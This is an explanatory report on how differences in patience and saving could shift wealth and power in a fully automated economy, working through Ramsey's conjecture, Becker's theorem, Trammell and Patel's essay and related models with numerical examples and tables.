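# How Differences in Patience Shape Who Holds Power After Advanced AI

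## What is time preference, and why might it decide who holds power after advanced AI?

Time preference is how strongly a person or institution prefers having something now to having it later. Economists study it mainly because it affects saving. More patient people spend less of their income each year and reinvest more. Because investments earn returns, patient people tend to end up with a larger share of total wealth. Wages, taxes, wars, deaths and spendthrift heirs have so far kept this tendency in check. Some economists and writers on artificial intelligence think it could grow much stronger once machines do the work and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. No such economy has existed, so claims about it rest on models and extrapolation from the present.

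Suppose two owners each have $10 million and earn 5 per cent a year. The first spends four fifths of her earnings and reinvests the rest, so her wealth grows by 1 per cent a year. The second spends one fifth and reinvests the rest, so his grows by 4 per cent. After 25 years he has about two thirds of their joint wealth, after 50 years 81 per cent, and after a century 95 per cent. By then she has also become richer, with $27 million, and for the first 47 years she spent more each year than he did. But he has $505 million, and their relative wealth matters if they ever bid for the same piece of land or back opposite sides in an election.

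The arithmetic is certain as long as both owners earn the same return, stick to their habits, pay no tax, suffer no losses, and either live for a century or leave everything to heirs who behave exactly as they did. In practice, none of these conditions lasts a century.

### The terms

The *discount rate* (ρ) is the yearly rate at which an actor marks down future benefits only because they come later. At a rate of 3 per cent, a benefit 25 years away counts for a little under half as much as one today. At 1 per cent it counts for nearly four fifths as much, and at zero it counts the same. In this report, "patient" means having a low discount rate and "impatient" means having a high one. Neither word is meant as praise or blame.

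The *saving rate* is the fraction of income that an actor reinvests instead of spending. The first owner above saves 20 per cent and the second saves 80 per cent. The *return*, r, is what a unit of invested wealth earns in a year after wear and tear. Researchers can estimate saving rates and returns from accounts and tax records, but they can't observe discount rates directly.

*Curvature*, θ, describes how quickly an extra dollar of spending loses value to an actor as she spends more. In the form economists use most, doubling a person's spending divides the value of her next dollar by 2 to the power θ. The next dollar is then worth half as much if θ is 1, and an eighth as much if θ is 3. A person with high curvature wants to spread her spending evenly over time. If she expects to be far richer in twenty years, she sees little point in saving for her wealthier later self, so she will spend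 freely now even if her discount rate is zero.

Capital is everything productive other than labour, from a barber's scissors to a data centre. An actor's *wealth share* is the fraction of all privately held wealth that the actor owns. The *capital share* is the fraction of total income that goes to owners of capital; the rest goes to wages. The essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) puts the capital share in the developed world at 20 to 40 per cent historically. At that share, a family that owned 10 per cent of a country's capital and earned the average return on it would receive 2 to 4 per cent of the country's income. If the capital share rose to 100 per cent, the same family would receive 10 per cent.

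Many economists expect that rise under *full automation*, a state in which capital is abundant and human labour isn't needed to produce what people value. Some people might still work because they like to or because customers prefer a human, but their wages would be a very small share of total income.

### Other reasons to save or spend

A person's saving rate is a poor guide to their discount rate, because people save and spend for many reasons unrelated to impatience. Predicting who will gain power requires separating impatience from those other reasons.

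An 80-year-old who runs down her savings may care about the distant future as much as anyone and simply not expect to see it. In an essay on long-term comparisons, the philosopher Toby Ord separates these two considerations. He multiplies the value of what happens at each time t by a discount function d(t) and by S(t), the chance of surviving at least until t, then adds up the results. Ord has the survival of humanity in mind, but the same separation works for a single life. If a person has a discount rate of ρ, faces a constant yearly risk of death m, and does not care what happens to her money after she dies, she behaves like an immortal with a discount rate of ρ + m. With a discount rate of 1 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of death, she looks to an outsider like someone who discounts at 3 per cent. If medicine removed that risk, she would save more without having become more patient.

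Fear of loss can lead people to save or to spend. People who worry about illness or unemployment put money aside, while those who worry that war or seizure will wipe out their savings have reason to spend them first. The second worry comes up often in arguments about AI, since humans might lose control of the systems, or whoever controls them might distribute wealth on entirely new terms. Someone who spends more because she thinks this is likely has lowered her estimate of the return on saving, but her discount rate may still be zero.

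Satiation is the point at which more resources do almost nothing to help an actor get what it wants. A satiated owner has no particular reason to save, but there is also nothing more she wants to buy, so her income may pile up by default. An observer would find it hard to tell her from a very patient investor.

Care for heirs matters over any period longer than a lifetime. Someone can be patient about his own old age but indifferent to what happens after it, in which case his fortune stops growing when he dies. Trammell and Patel think most people care somewhat about money they leave to heirs, but less than about money they will spend themselves later. They cite an estimate by the economists Wojciech Kopczuk and Joseph Lupton that around half of what people leave behind is money they had meant to live on, and left only because they died sooner than they had planned for. If that is right,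 today's rich care less about their descendants than the size of their bequests suggests.

Finally, some people want wealth for its own sake, for the status it brings, or for the pleasure of watching it grow. They save without planning to spend, so they can accumulate wealth faster than a patient altruist even if they have a high discount rate. An AI system with such a goal would do the same. Patel devoted a segment of his 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell to this possibility, for both humans and AIs.

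Trammell and Patel observe that in an economy where almost all income comes from investments, whoever persistently saves more will eventually be among those with the highest incomes, whatever their reason for saving. But the reason can affect whether the saving persists. People who save in case they lose their jobs will no longer have that reason once nobody lives on a wage, and people who spend because life is short will no longer have that reason if lives become much longer. A person's taste for accumulating wealth may end when they die, while a foundation's charter can bind trustees who never met the founder. Today's saving rates can be measured, but they are a weak guide to future rates, and the actors who save most now may not be the ones who save most under full automation.

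### From wealth to power

Power here means control over resources and, through them, over what gets produced, which laws pass and who can use force. Wealth gives control over resources almost by definition. The idea that it also gives control over production, laws and force is an assumption, separate from any claim about patience.

The assumption fails for some kinds of ownership. Trammell and Patel mention that two private firms produce 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, which adds very little to income inequality. But they would expect concentrated ownership of capital in general to bring a worrying concentration of political and military power.

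Automation might strengthen this link. L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that AI able to replace human labour would make those who already hold power more effective and more entrenched, and would give society less reason to care about people. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do more or less any mental work a human can.) Part of his argument is that money would buy talent more easily. Today, a rich person who wants results has to find talented people, who are rare, hard for an outsider to judge and often committed to their own projects. With AI, anyone who can pay for the computing power could run as many copies of an equally talented system as they liked.

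Even if patient people come to own most of the world's capital, they may not hold most of the power. A government that can tax or confiscate a fortune has power over its owner, however patiently the owner built it up. Trammell and Patel also suggest that power may come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and that the ability to destroy could remain widespread after most people are no longer economically useful. Neither these doubts nor the case that wealth will bring power has been tested in an automated economy.

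### How the idea developed

In 1928, the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey published a paper on how much a nation should save. Near the end, he considered people who discount the future at different rates, and conjectured that the most patient would end up owning all the capital while everyone else lived at subsistence level. Economists have since worked out when this conjecture holds.

Ramsey's model included people who worked for wages. In the 2010s, the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to a world with machine intelligence in an essay called "Machine intelligence and capital". He described a deliberately naive model in which patient investors gradually come to own nearly everything, and argued that machine intelligence could bring the real world much closer to it. Christiano preferred to speak of values, rather than people, controlling resources. This is useful because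 a family, a church or a charitable trust can pursue one aim for centuries even if all its members are replaced every few decades, and the discount rate then belongs to the aim rather than to the members.

Discount rates came up again in the replies to L Rudolf L's post of 28 December 2024. His larger fear was that if labour no longer offers a way up, society might freeze, with those who held capital at the time of the transition permanently on top. One commenter on LessWrong replied that people discount the future at different rates, so influence would at first keep shifting slowly towards those with lower rates. Another reader applied the same mechanism to the objection that personal wants would soon be cheap to satisfy, making it hardly worthwhile to save for a world after AGI. He replied that someone with altruistic aims could still find uses for the money, and with a low discount rate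 could expect a rising share of the total.

The commenter's point about stasis is sound but limited. In the example of the two owners, the second owner's share rises by 31 percentage points in the first 50 years but by only 14 in the next 50, because less remains to gain. Once the most patient people hold almost everything, shares stop changing and stasis returns with different people on top. Shares also shift only among people who own wealth. By Trammell and Patel's count, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so they have no net wealth to grow, however patient they are.

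The process could also end early through lock-in, a state in which the distribution of power, or the rules that govern it, can no longer change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Whether anyone would build them is a separate question. If such institutions froze the distribution of power within a few decades of full automation, a shift that takes a century would come too late, and the distribution of wealth and force at the moment of lock-in would matter far more than anyone's discount rate. If they instead froze rules that protect property and leave owners free to save, the patient would have all the time they need.

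The fullest recent statement of the idea is an essay by Trammell and Patel, published on 29 December 2025. It discusses the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this is probably wrong about the past but probably right about an automated future. In a short notice for the essay, Patel wrote that the galaxies will go to the descendants of "the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors". The essay itself is more careful, and lists patience as one of several advantages, along with starting out rich, taking the right amount of risk and being able to bind oneself and one's heirs to a plan.

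Trammell and Patel do not predict when such an economy might arrive, and forecasts made in 2026 of when machines could do nearly all human work differ by decades. The date affects the outcome because it determines who owns what when the compounding starts.

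## How does a gap in patience become a gap in wealth, and how fast?

The opening example assumed saving rates of 80 and 20 per cent for its two owners. To tie wealth to patience, we have to derive saving rates from what each owner wants, and economists have a standard method for this. The simplest version leaves out wages and holds the return fixed. Economists call an economy with a fixed return *linear* because output is proportional to capital. Twice as many machines produce twice as much, so the return does not fall as machines accumulate.

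Both assumptions are reasoned guesses about full automation. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that once AI performs every essential task, ownership of capital alone determines how income is distributed in the long run. Today, the return on capital falls as machines are added, largely because there are too few people to work them. Trammell and Patel expect that constraint to disappear once machines need no workers. The next section covers economies with wages.

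### From a discount rate to a growth rate

Consider an owner deciding whether to spend one more dollar this year or invest it. If she invests it at a return of r, she has 1 + r dollars next year. Two things count against waiting. One is her discount rate, ρ. The other is her curvature: if her spending grows by g a year, an extra dollar will do less for her next year, which takes off roughly another θ × g. As long as r is larger than ρ + θg, she gains by saving more. If r is smaller, she gains by spending more. Her best plan leaves nothing to gain either way, so

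r = ρ + θg, and therefore g = (r − ρ)/θ.

Economists call the first equation the Ramsey rule, after Ramsey's 1928 paper. It gives the growth rate of her spending. Her wealth grows at the same rate, because an owner with twice the fortune faces the same choice at twice the scale and so spends the same fraction of it. What she earns and does not add to her wealth, she spends, so each year she spends the fraction

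r − g = (ρ + (θ − 1)r)/θ

of everything she owns. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, proves that this is the only optimal plan, when one exists.

When θ = 1, the formula reduces to ρ, so an owner spends a share of her wealth each year equal to her discount rate, whatever the return. At a return of 5 per cent, the wealth of an owner with a discount rate of 1 per cent grows by 4 per cent a year, and that of an owner with a rate of 3 per cent grows by 2 per cent. By the same formula, the two owners in the opening example behave like people with discount rates of 1 and 4 per cent.

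If θ is 2 and the return is 5 per cent, an owner who does not discount at all still spends 2.5 per cent of her wealth a year, half her income, solely because of the curvature of her utility. If θ is 1, she has no best plan. The formula gives zero spending, but spending nothing for ever is the worst plan of all, and whatever positive fraction she plans to spend each year, she would do better to spend a smaller one and let the rest grow.

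Trammell's general condition is that a solution exists only if the discount rate ρ is above (1 − θ)r, where r is the return. Any θ above 1 satisfies this, as long as the return is positive and the discount rate isn't negative. When θ is below 1, the minimum discount rate rises with the return. At θ = 0.9, an owner needs a discount rate above 0.5 per cent when the return is 5 per cent, and above 3 per cent when the return is 30 per cent.

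Some real people may be in this position. Trammell cites a survey of donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. Of the 377 who answered a question on time preference, 44 per cent reported a rate of zero. Curvature may also be low for a donor whose cause could absorb almost any sum without much loss of effect. In the model, a donor with both a zero rate and low curvature would never have a reason to stop investing and start giving. Her fund would grow at the full return until something outside the model, such as a risk of losing the money or an end to growth, gave her a reason to give.

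If the return on capital is fixed, a household can also lose share of total wealth without becoming poorer. Hayashi (2020) notes in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution* that under a constant return, households with discount rates below the return grow rich without limit, while the wealth of those with rates above it dwindles towards nothing. If full automation brought returns of 30 per cent, nearly everybody who owned some capital would have a discount rate below the return, so even the less patient among them would become enormously richer as their share fell.

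### How fast the shares move

If two groups have the same curvature θ and earn the same return r, the ratio of patient to impatient wealth grows each year at the difference in their discount rates divided by θ. The return doesn't affect this ratio because it raises both groups' growth rates equally. Suppose the discount rates are 1 and 3 per cent and θ = 1. When the return is 30 per cent, the patient group's wealth grows by 29 per cent a year and the impatient group's by 27 per cent. When the return is 2 per cent, the patient group's wealth grows by 1 per cent a year and the impatient group's shrinks by 1 per cent. In both cases the ratio rises by 2 per cent a year.

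Suppose the patient group starts with 10 per cent of all wealth, so that the impatient group has nine times as much. If the ratio of patient to impatient wealth grows by 2 per cent a year, the two groups are equally wealthy after about 110 years. The patient group holds 90 per cent of all wealth after about 220 years and 99 per cent after about 340. If θ is 2, all these times double.

A gap of two percentage points is small compared with the differences found in surveys. *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005) cites a finding by the economists John Warner and Saul Pleeter that individual discount rates range from 0 to 70 per cent a year. Experts disagree too. Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018) quotes a survey of economists in which the most common answer for the rate of time preference was zero, the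 median was 0.5 per cent and the mean was 1.1 per cent. But those economists were advising on public policy, and ordinary respondents are usually choosing between now and next year, so these figures don't show what discount rate the owners of large fortunes apply over a lifetime, let alone over three centuries.

Curvature matters just as much, but less is known about it. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, inferred both numbers for 79,273 people in 76 countries from questions about patience and risk. Average curvature was 2.0 for men and 2.5 for women. At those values, the patient group would need 220 to 275 years to catch up. The figures are rough because Dong and colleagues stretched the public's answers to match the range of answers from about 200 professional economists in another survey.

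The calculation also depends on the gap lasting. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, built a model in which some people die each year and their heirs draw a new degree of patience at random. That alone kept the most patient from ending up with everything. As a rough calculation with θ = 1, suppose two equally rich families each have their discount rate set at 1 or 3 per cent by a separate coin toss every 30 years. After 330 years, one family will typically be about four times as rich as the other. If one family had kept the low rate throughout and the other the high rate, the more patient family would be over 700 times as rich.

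The shares move much faster when two funders support the same public good, meaning something that serves everyone who cares about it regardless of who pays, such as research into a disease. The impatient funder already spends more in the early years than the patient one would choose, so the patient one does best to save his money for later. In the simplest equilibrium of Trammell's model, the impatient funder pays for everything until her money runs out, and the patient funder spends nothing until then. With the same starting shares and discount rates as before, and θ = 1, Trammell's formulas imply that the two funds are equal after about 59 years and that the impatient one is empty after about 90. In other equilibria, the two share the funding. The result also assumes that they want exactly the same thing, which is rare even among donors to the same charity.

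### When the return matters

The return drops out of the comparison only because owners adjust their saving to it. At a return of 5 per cent and θ = 1, an owner with a discount rate of 1 per cent reinvests 80 per cent of her income, and one with a discount rate of 3 per cent reinvests 40 per cent. At a return of 30 per cent, they reinvest 97 and 90 per cent. The less patient owner's saving rate rises more, which narrows the gap between the saving rates just enough to keep the gap between their growth rates at two percentage points.

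People may instead save a fixed share of their income. Their wealth then grows at the saving rate times the return, so a higher return widens the gap between high and low savers' growth rates. At a return of 30 per cent, someone who reinvests 90 per cent of her income grows her wealth by 27 per cent a year, while someone who reinvests 70 per cent grows his by 21 per cent. If the higher saver starts with 10 per cent of their combined wealth, she catches up in about 37 years. At a return of 5 per cent, she would take 220 years.

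| Behaviour of the two groups | Years from 10% to 50% | Years from 10% to 90% | Years from 10% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rates of 1% and 3%, θ = 1, any return | 110 | 220 | 340 |
| Discount rates of 1% and 3%, θ = 2, any return | 220 | 440 | 680 |
| Fixed saving rates of 90% and 70%, return of 5% | 220 | 440 | 680 |
| Fixed saving rates of 90% and 70%, return of 30% | 37 | 73 | 113 |

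Whether full automation speeds up the patient's rise therefore depends on how owners decide what to save. If they plan as the model assumes, shares of wealth would shift no faster at a 30 per cent return than at 5 per cent, but if they reinvest a fixed fraction of their returns out of habit, shares would shift six times as fast. The same habit implies more impatience when returns are higher. With θ = 1, an owner who reinvests only 70 per cent of a 30 per cent return acts as though she discounts at 9 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent when the return is 5 per cent. Some people might save this way, particularly if they think of the income from a fortune as money to spend and the fortune itself as money to keep. No one has observed a whole population of owners earning 30 per cent a year for decades, so the evidence can't settle how they would behave.

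The return also matters if the groups differ in curvature. Suppose the patient owner has a discount rate of 1 per cent and a θ of 3, while the impatient owner has a discount rate of 3 per cent and a θ of 1. At any return above 4 per cent, the impatient owner's wealth grows faster, because the patient owner's high curvature limits her saving. At a return of 30 per cent, her wealth grows by just under 10 per cent a year and his by 27 per cent.

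Even small differences in curvature matter a lot at high returns. Dong and colleagues estimated almost the same average discount rate for men and women, 3.1 against 3.3 per cent. With those averages and the two curvature estimates, the growth formula implies that men's wealth grows faster by about 0.3 percentage points a year at a 5 per cent return and 2.8 points at 30 per cent. Curvature accounts for all but 0.1 points of the larger gap. The survey is too coarse to support forecasts about men and women, but the arithmetic suggests that in a fast-growing automated economy, patience may matter less than how quickly extra consumption loses its value to an owner as she gets richer. Curvature also governs how people treat risky returns, which a later section discusses.

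Finally, if returns are high, the model may stop applying before 110 years have passed. Trammell and Patel expect returns under full automation to be many times higher than 5 per cent. At a return of 30 per cent, with θ = 1, the impatient group's fortune grows by 27 per cent a year and is a billion times its original size after 77 years. By then the patient group's share has risen only from 10 to 34 per cent. The return seems unlikely to stay constant through a billionfold expansion, and if growth ran into physical limits first, the model would stop applying before most of the shift in shares had happened.

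### Whether wealth concentrates or disperses

Wealth gradually shifts towards patient people, and whether it ends up in more hands or fewer depends on who they are.

In a simple example, nine founders of AI companies each own a tenth of the world's private wealth and discount at 3 per cent, while a million small holders share the last tenth equally and discount at 1 per cent. Everyone has a θ of 1. At the start, each founder is a million times as rich as each small holder. The founders' share of wealth falls every year. Together they own half of that wealth after 110 years and 1 per cent after 340, by which time wealth is spread far more equally than at the start. Even then, a founder's heirs are still about 1,100 times as rich as a small holder's, and the two become equally rich only after about 690 years.

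Swap the discount rates and the opposite happens. The founders begin with 90 per cent and hold 99 per cent after 120 years.

If founders and small holders are equally patient, the founders keep their 90 per cent for good. Trammell and Patel reach the same result for incomes. After full automation, if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks, saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would stay at its existing level, which could be very high. They give the example of a Gini index of 0.95, on a scale where 0 means all incomes are equal and 1 means one person gets everything. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

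Wealth that has dispersed may later concentrate again, because a million people are unlikely to share one discount rate. If a single small holder discounted at 0.5 per cent while the rest stayed at 1 per cent, her family would eventually own nearly everything. But the family would start with a millionth of the small holders' wealth, and its wealth would grow only half a percentage point a year faster than theirs, so it would need almost 2,800 years to match the others combined. Wealth could spread out for centuries before it began to concentrate again, and few forecasts about institutions or property are worth much over that long a period.

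Because the patient gain by compounding, each doubling of the impatient group's lead adds 35 years to the time the patient need to catch up, given a gap of 2 points and θ = 1. A tenfold increase adds 115 years. Ownership at the moment of transition therefore matters a great deal. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a contest for control of AI labour in which households that are richer when transformative AI arrives capture more of the wealth it creates. One parameter sets the size of this advantage. At zero, every household gets the same share, at one, shares are proportional to wealth, and at very high values, the richest take nearly everything. The advantage is an assumption of the model, so the paper isn't evidence that it will occur. But if the real value turned out to be well above one, a single reallocation could outweigh more than a century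 of compounding by the patient.

Starting wealth may also affect patience. The economist Irving Fisher suggested in 1930 that being poor makes people impatient, and Hayashi's model builds on this idea. His households can pay to make themselves more patient, mainly through education, and their patience decays if they stop. With a constant return, each household faces a dividing line that depends on how much capital and patience it starts with. A household above the line invests in patience, saves more and grows rich, while one below it lets its patience decay and runs down what it has. Two households with identical tastes can therefore end up in different classes because one began with more money.

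If something like that is true of real families, the founders in the example wouldn't stay impatient for 340 years, which weakens the case for dispersal. Hayashi grants that the evidence on what causes what is unclear. Studies link patience to wealth and schooling, but that could be because patient people get richer and stay in school longer.

### Why the average discount rate falls

As patient people gain wealth, their preferences count for more in the economy as a whole. Gollier and Zeckhauser worked out how much more for a group whose members each discount at a constant rate and divide the group's income efficiently over time, with the impatient taking more early on and the patient more later. The group behaves like a single person whose discount rate is a weighted average of the members' rates. Each member's weight depends on her tolerance for swings in spending, which is proportional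 to her spending if all members have the same θ.

As the patient do a growing share of the spending, their weight in the average rises and the average falls towards the lowest rate in the group, even though no member becomes more patient. In the running example, with θ = 1, the average starts at 2.9 per cent because the impatient do nearly all the spending. It falls to 2.5 per cent when the two groups have equal wealth, 1.5 per cent after 220 years and just under 1.1 per cent after 340.

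The group's discount rate can fall abruptly. Gollier and Zeckhauser give a case with individual discount rates of 5 and 20 per cent and a θ of only 0.1, so that neither person much minds large swings in spending. The impatient one takes almost everything for the first nine years and the patient one almost everything afterwards, so the group's rate drops from nearly 20 per cent to nearly 5. They also point out an exception, a patient member who can't tolerate any change in her spending, who has no weight in the group's rate however low her own is.

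Averages of opinions show the same pattern. In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman collected the views of 2,160 economists on the right discount rate for public projects. He found that even if each economist believes in a constant rate, the spread of their views makes the effective rate for society decline over time. Suppose half the experts favour 1 per cent and half favour 3. The effective rate is 2 per cent at first, 1.5 per cent after 50 years and 1.2 per cent after 100. The second half value a benefit 100 years away so little that they hardly affect the total. Dong and colleagues call the end point of this process "a dictatorship of the patient". In their data, the size of the minority who don't discount at all affected the result, but the general spread of discount rates had no systematic effect.

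Weitzman's average follows the same algebra as wealth. After 100 years the patient experts have 88 per cent of the weight, which is also the share of wealth that a patient group would own by then if it started with half and θ were 1. But Weitzman's weights apply to the experts' views, not to wealth, and his result is advice about how to weigh those views. Gollier disputes this advice in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, where he argues that no standard account of what society wants supports the rule in general. The result for wealth doesn't depend on that dispute, since it describes who ends up with the money.

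The effect of a falling average on an economy depends on whether the return can change. In Gollier and Zeckhauser's model, members share a fixed flow of income and cannot build more machines. Trammell notes that in such markets, interest rates fall as patient people lend to impatient ones and come to dominate. In a linear economy, technology fixes the return, so saving and growth adjust instead. In the running example with a return of 5 per cent, the two groups together reinvest 44 per cent of their income at first and about 80 per cent after 340 years, so growth rises from 2.2 to 4 per cent a year.

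## What have economists proved about patience when people still earn wages?

In every economy so far, people have earned wages, and capital has become less productive as owners added more of it per worker. Under those conditions, wealth eventually stops shifting towards patient owners, and economists can prove where it stops. At that point the patient own all the capital, but most of the income still goes to everyone else.

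Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, guessed the first half of this. The first proof came half a century later and does not include his prediction that everyone else would live at subsistence level.

### Ramsey's conjecture and its proofs

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, studied an economy of households that live forever, each with its own fixed discount rate. Each such household represents a family whose members care about their descendants as much as about themselves. Households earn wages and can save but not borrow. The return on capital falls as capital per worker rises.

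Becker found exactly one steady state, a situation that repeats unchanged from year to year. In it, the return on capital equals the lowest discount rate in the population. The most patient household owns all the capital, and every other household owns none and spends exactly what it earns. Hayashi adds that this is true regardless of who earned more or who began with more capital.

To see why, take two groups with discount rates of 2 and 4 per cent in a country short of capital, where the return is 8 per cent. Both groups gain by saving. Their saving adds machines, and since the number of workers is fixed, each new machine adds less output than the one before, so the return falls. Once it drops below about 4 per cent, the impatient group spends more than its income and sells its capital to the patient group, which still gains by saving. The return keeps falling until it reaches 2 per cent,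 when the patient group has no reason to save more or to spend down what it has.

Suen (2012) gives a shorter version of the same argument in *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income*. A household will hold a steady amount of wealth only if the return equals its discount rate. An economy has one return, which can match only one discount rate. That rate has to be the lowest, because at any higher return the most patient household would keep accumulating wealth and push the return down.

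In Becker's economy, curvature (θ) doesn't affect who ends up with the capital, because θ matters only when spending changes over time, and in a steady state spending is constant. θ does matter when the economy grows. If wages rise by g a year, a household keeps its share of total spending only if its own spending grows at the same rate, and the return on capital settles at the lowest value of ρ + θg among households, where ρ is the discount rate. With growth of 2 per cent, a household with a discount rate of 2 per cent and a θ of 3 needs a return of 8 per cent to keep up. One with a discount rate of 4 per cent and a θ of 1 needs only 6 per cent, so the less patient household ends up with all the capital.

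Becker's theorem describes the resting point but doesn't establish whether an economy gets there. Robert Becker and Ciprian Foias showed in 1987 that in models that move in yearly steps, the capital stock can rise and fall forever. They also showed that the most patient household ends up with all the capital if total income from capital always rises as capital is added. In *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing*, Becker, Borissov and Dubey (2015) construct an example with two households in which the yield on a unit of capital alternates forever between eight units and half a unit. The more patient household in this example owns all the capital throughout, so the swings affect how much capital exists but not who owns it.

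In 2013, Tapan Mitra and Gerhard Sorger studied a model in which time runs continuously, as it did in Ramsey's paper. They proved that whatever path the economy takes, there is a finite date after which the most patient household owns everything.

In these models, impatient people run out of capital at a finite date because they can fall back on a wage. Suppose the return has already fallen to 2 per cent, and a household has a discount rate of 4 per cent, a θ of 1 and savings worth five years' wages. Its best plan is to start by spending 56 per cent more than its wage and then cut its spending by 2 per cent a year. Its savings run out after about 22 years, when its spending has fallen to its wage. If it started with savings worth 100 years' wages, they would last about 88 years. A household with no wage would never use up its savings, because it would then have nothing to spend. It would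 spend 4 per cent of its wealth each year, so its wealth would shrink by 2 per cent a year, and after 22 years it would still have 64 per cent left.

### How much the patient gain

A household that owns no capital may still be well off, so Becker's result is less extreme than it sounds. Suppose a third of income always goes to owners of capital and the rest to workers. In the first country, every household discounts the future at 4 per cent a year, and the average household has an income of $60,000, with $40,000 from wages and $20,000 from capital worth $500,000.

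If a tenth of the households instead discount at 2 per cent, the return halves in the new steady state, which requires twice as much capital for each dollar of income. With the standard production function, in which the capital share is constant, output per household and wages both rise by 41 per cent, bringing output per household to about $85,000. The impatient households own nothing and earn about $56,600 each, only 6 per cent less than they would have had in a country with no patient people. Their ancestors also benefited from spending the capital.

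The patient households do far better, receiving about $339,000 a year each. Together they own all the capital and receive 40 per cent of all income, 33 per cent from capital and 7 per cent from wages. If they made up 1 per cent of households instead of 10, they would receive 34 per cent of all income. Trammell and Patel give a range of 20 to 40 per cent for the capital share in developed countries. Over that range, the patient tenth would receive between 28 and 46 per cent of all income.

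In the linear economy of the last section, each increase in an owner's share of wealth raised her share of income by the same amount, up to 100 per cent. When people still earn wages, those wages limit her share. However patient she is, she can't buy the two thirds of income that goes to labour, and her saving raises the wages of people who save nothing. The limit lasts only as long as production needs workers.

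The figures are calculated from a simplified model, and in one respect they make the impatient look better off than they should. The steady state requires capital worth nearly 17 years of national income because the example leaves out growth and risk, both of which would keep the return higher and the capital stock smaller.

### If people can sell their future wages

The limit also depends on Becker's rule against borrowing. Without it, impatient people would borrow against next year's wages from patient people. Becker, Borissov and Dubey study the case where every household can borrow against its wages for the next N periods.

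There is still only one steady state, with the same capital stock, output and return as before. But the most patient household now is owed everybody else's debts as well as owning all the capital. The other households have borrowed as much as the rule allows. Each year they use their whole wage to repay debt and live on a new loan against the wage they will earn N years later. Lenders discount that wage at the return, r, which equals the most patient household's discount rate, so each impatient household spends its wage divided by (1 + r) to the power N.

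The table shows this formula's results for the example, where the return is 2 per cent, the capital share is one third and a tenth of the population is patient.

| Years of wages a household can pledge | Debt of each impatient household, in years of wages | Its spending, as a share of its wage | Patient tenth's share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| 10 | 9 | 82% | 51% |
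| 30 | 22 | 55% | 67% |
| 50 | 31 | 37% | 78% |
| 100 | 43 | 14% | 92% |

As the number of years grows, the outcome approaches one that Truman Bewley described in 1982. Bewley assumed complete markets, in which households can make any trade between present and future as long as they can repay. Impatient households then sell all their future income at the market price and spend the proceeds early, so their spending falls to nothing in the long run. The steady state describes only the period after they have spent the proceeds.

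Limits on borrowing against future wages therefore protect people who live on wages, as technology does. In the example, letting workers pledge 30 years of wages would raise the patient tenth's share of spending from 40 to 67 per cent without changing what the economy produces. Bankruptcy law and the ban on bonded labour keep real economies nearer to Becker's version than to Bewley's, but people do pledge some years of future earnings through mortgages and student loans.

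Becker and colleagues mention that easier borrowing would also leave the economy with less capital and lower output if inequality makes everyone more impatient. Other economists have suggested that inequality does this because it causes unrest and makes property less secure.

### When patience does not stay fixed

No country's wealth looks like Becker's steady state. Andolfatto and Redekop object that a large part of the population owns some wealth, and that not all of these owners are especially patient. Much of the later theory changes one of Becker's assumptions, and in the resulting models wealth stays spread out. Whether it would also stay spread out under full automation depends on whether the mechanism that keeps it spread out needs wages.

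In 1984 Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey modelled households that become less patient as they grow richer. A household therefore saves less as its wealth grows and eventually stops accumulating, while poorer, more patient households catch up. Andolfatto and Redekop point out that if all households have the same tastes, they all end up equally rich. If tastes differ, each household's wealth settles at the level where its own discount rate equals the return on savings. Suppose every household's discount rate rises by one percentage point each time its spending doubles, and one household's rate is two points lower than another's at any given level of spending. The more patient household ends up spending four times as much as the other, because its spending has to double two more times before its discount rate reaches the return.

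This mechanism works even without wages. In a linear economy with a high return, both households' wealth might keep growing for a very long time, but the richer one would become impatient sooner, and the ratio of their wealth would still approach roughly four. The mechanism would stop working only if discount rates levelled off. Shares of wealth would then stay fixed if everyone's rate were the same, but if the rates differed, the most patient would start to pull ahead again.

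People may not behave this way. Andolfatto and Redekop see no tendency for people who have built up wealth to accumulate less as they get richer. Fisher's view that poverty makes people impatient is nearly the opposite of the assumption that wealth does. Hamada's *The Fisherian Time Preference and the Evolution of Capital Ownership Patterns* (1989) combines the two views in a model of several countries that share one capital market. People in the model are less patient when they are very poor or very rich than at middle incomes. The model has three kinds of long-run equilibrium instead of Becker's one.

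If Fisher was right that people always become more patient as they grow wealthier, early advantages reinforce themselves. This would continue after wages disappear, since the families in Hayashi's model divide into savers and spenders even when the rate of return is constant. But Fisher's argument was about low incomes. If full automation lifted everyone well above poverty, through cheap goods or transfers, his reason for expecting differences in patience would weaken.

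Patience can also change between generations, as in Andolfatto and Redekop's model, where heirs draw their patience at random. With a return of 5 per cent and a 2 per cent yearly risk of death, people with discount rates below about 2.9 per cent build up wealth for as long as they live, and people with higher rates run theirs down. If they live long enough, the patient stop working and live on their investments, while the impatient have only their wages. If the population contains both kinds of people, and the wage and the return are constant, the distribution of wealth approaches the same long-run distribution wherever it starts.

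Andolfatto and Redekop believe they could reproduce any observed distribution of wealth by choosing a suitable distribution of patience, so a good fit is weak evidence for the model. The model is easier to test against data that include people's ages, because it predicts who should have how much wealth at each age.

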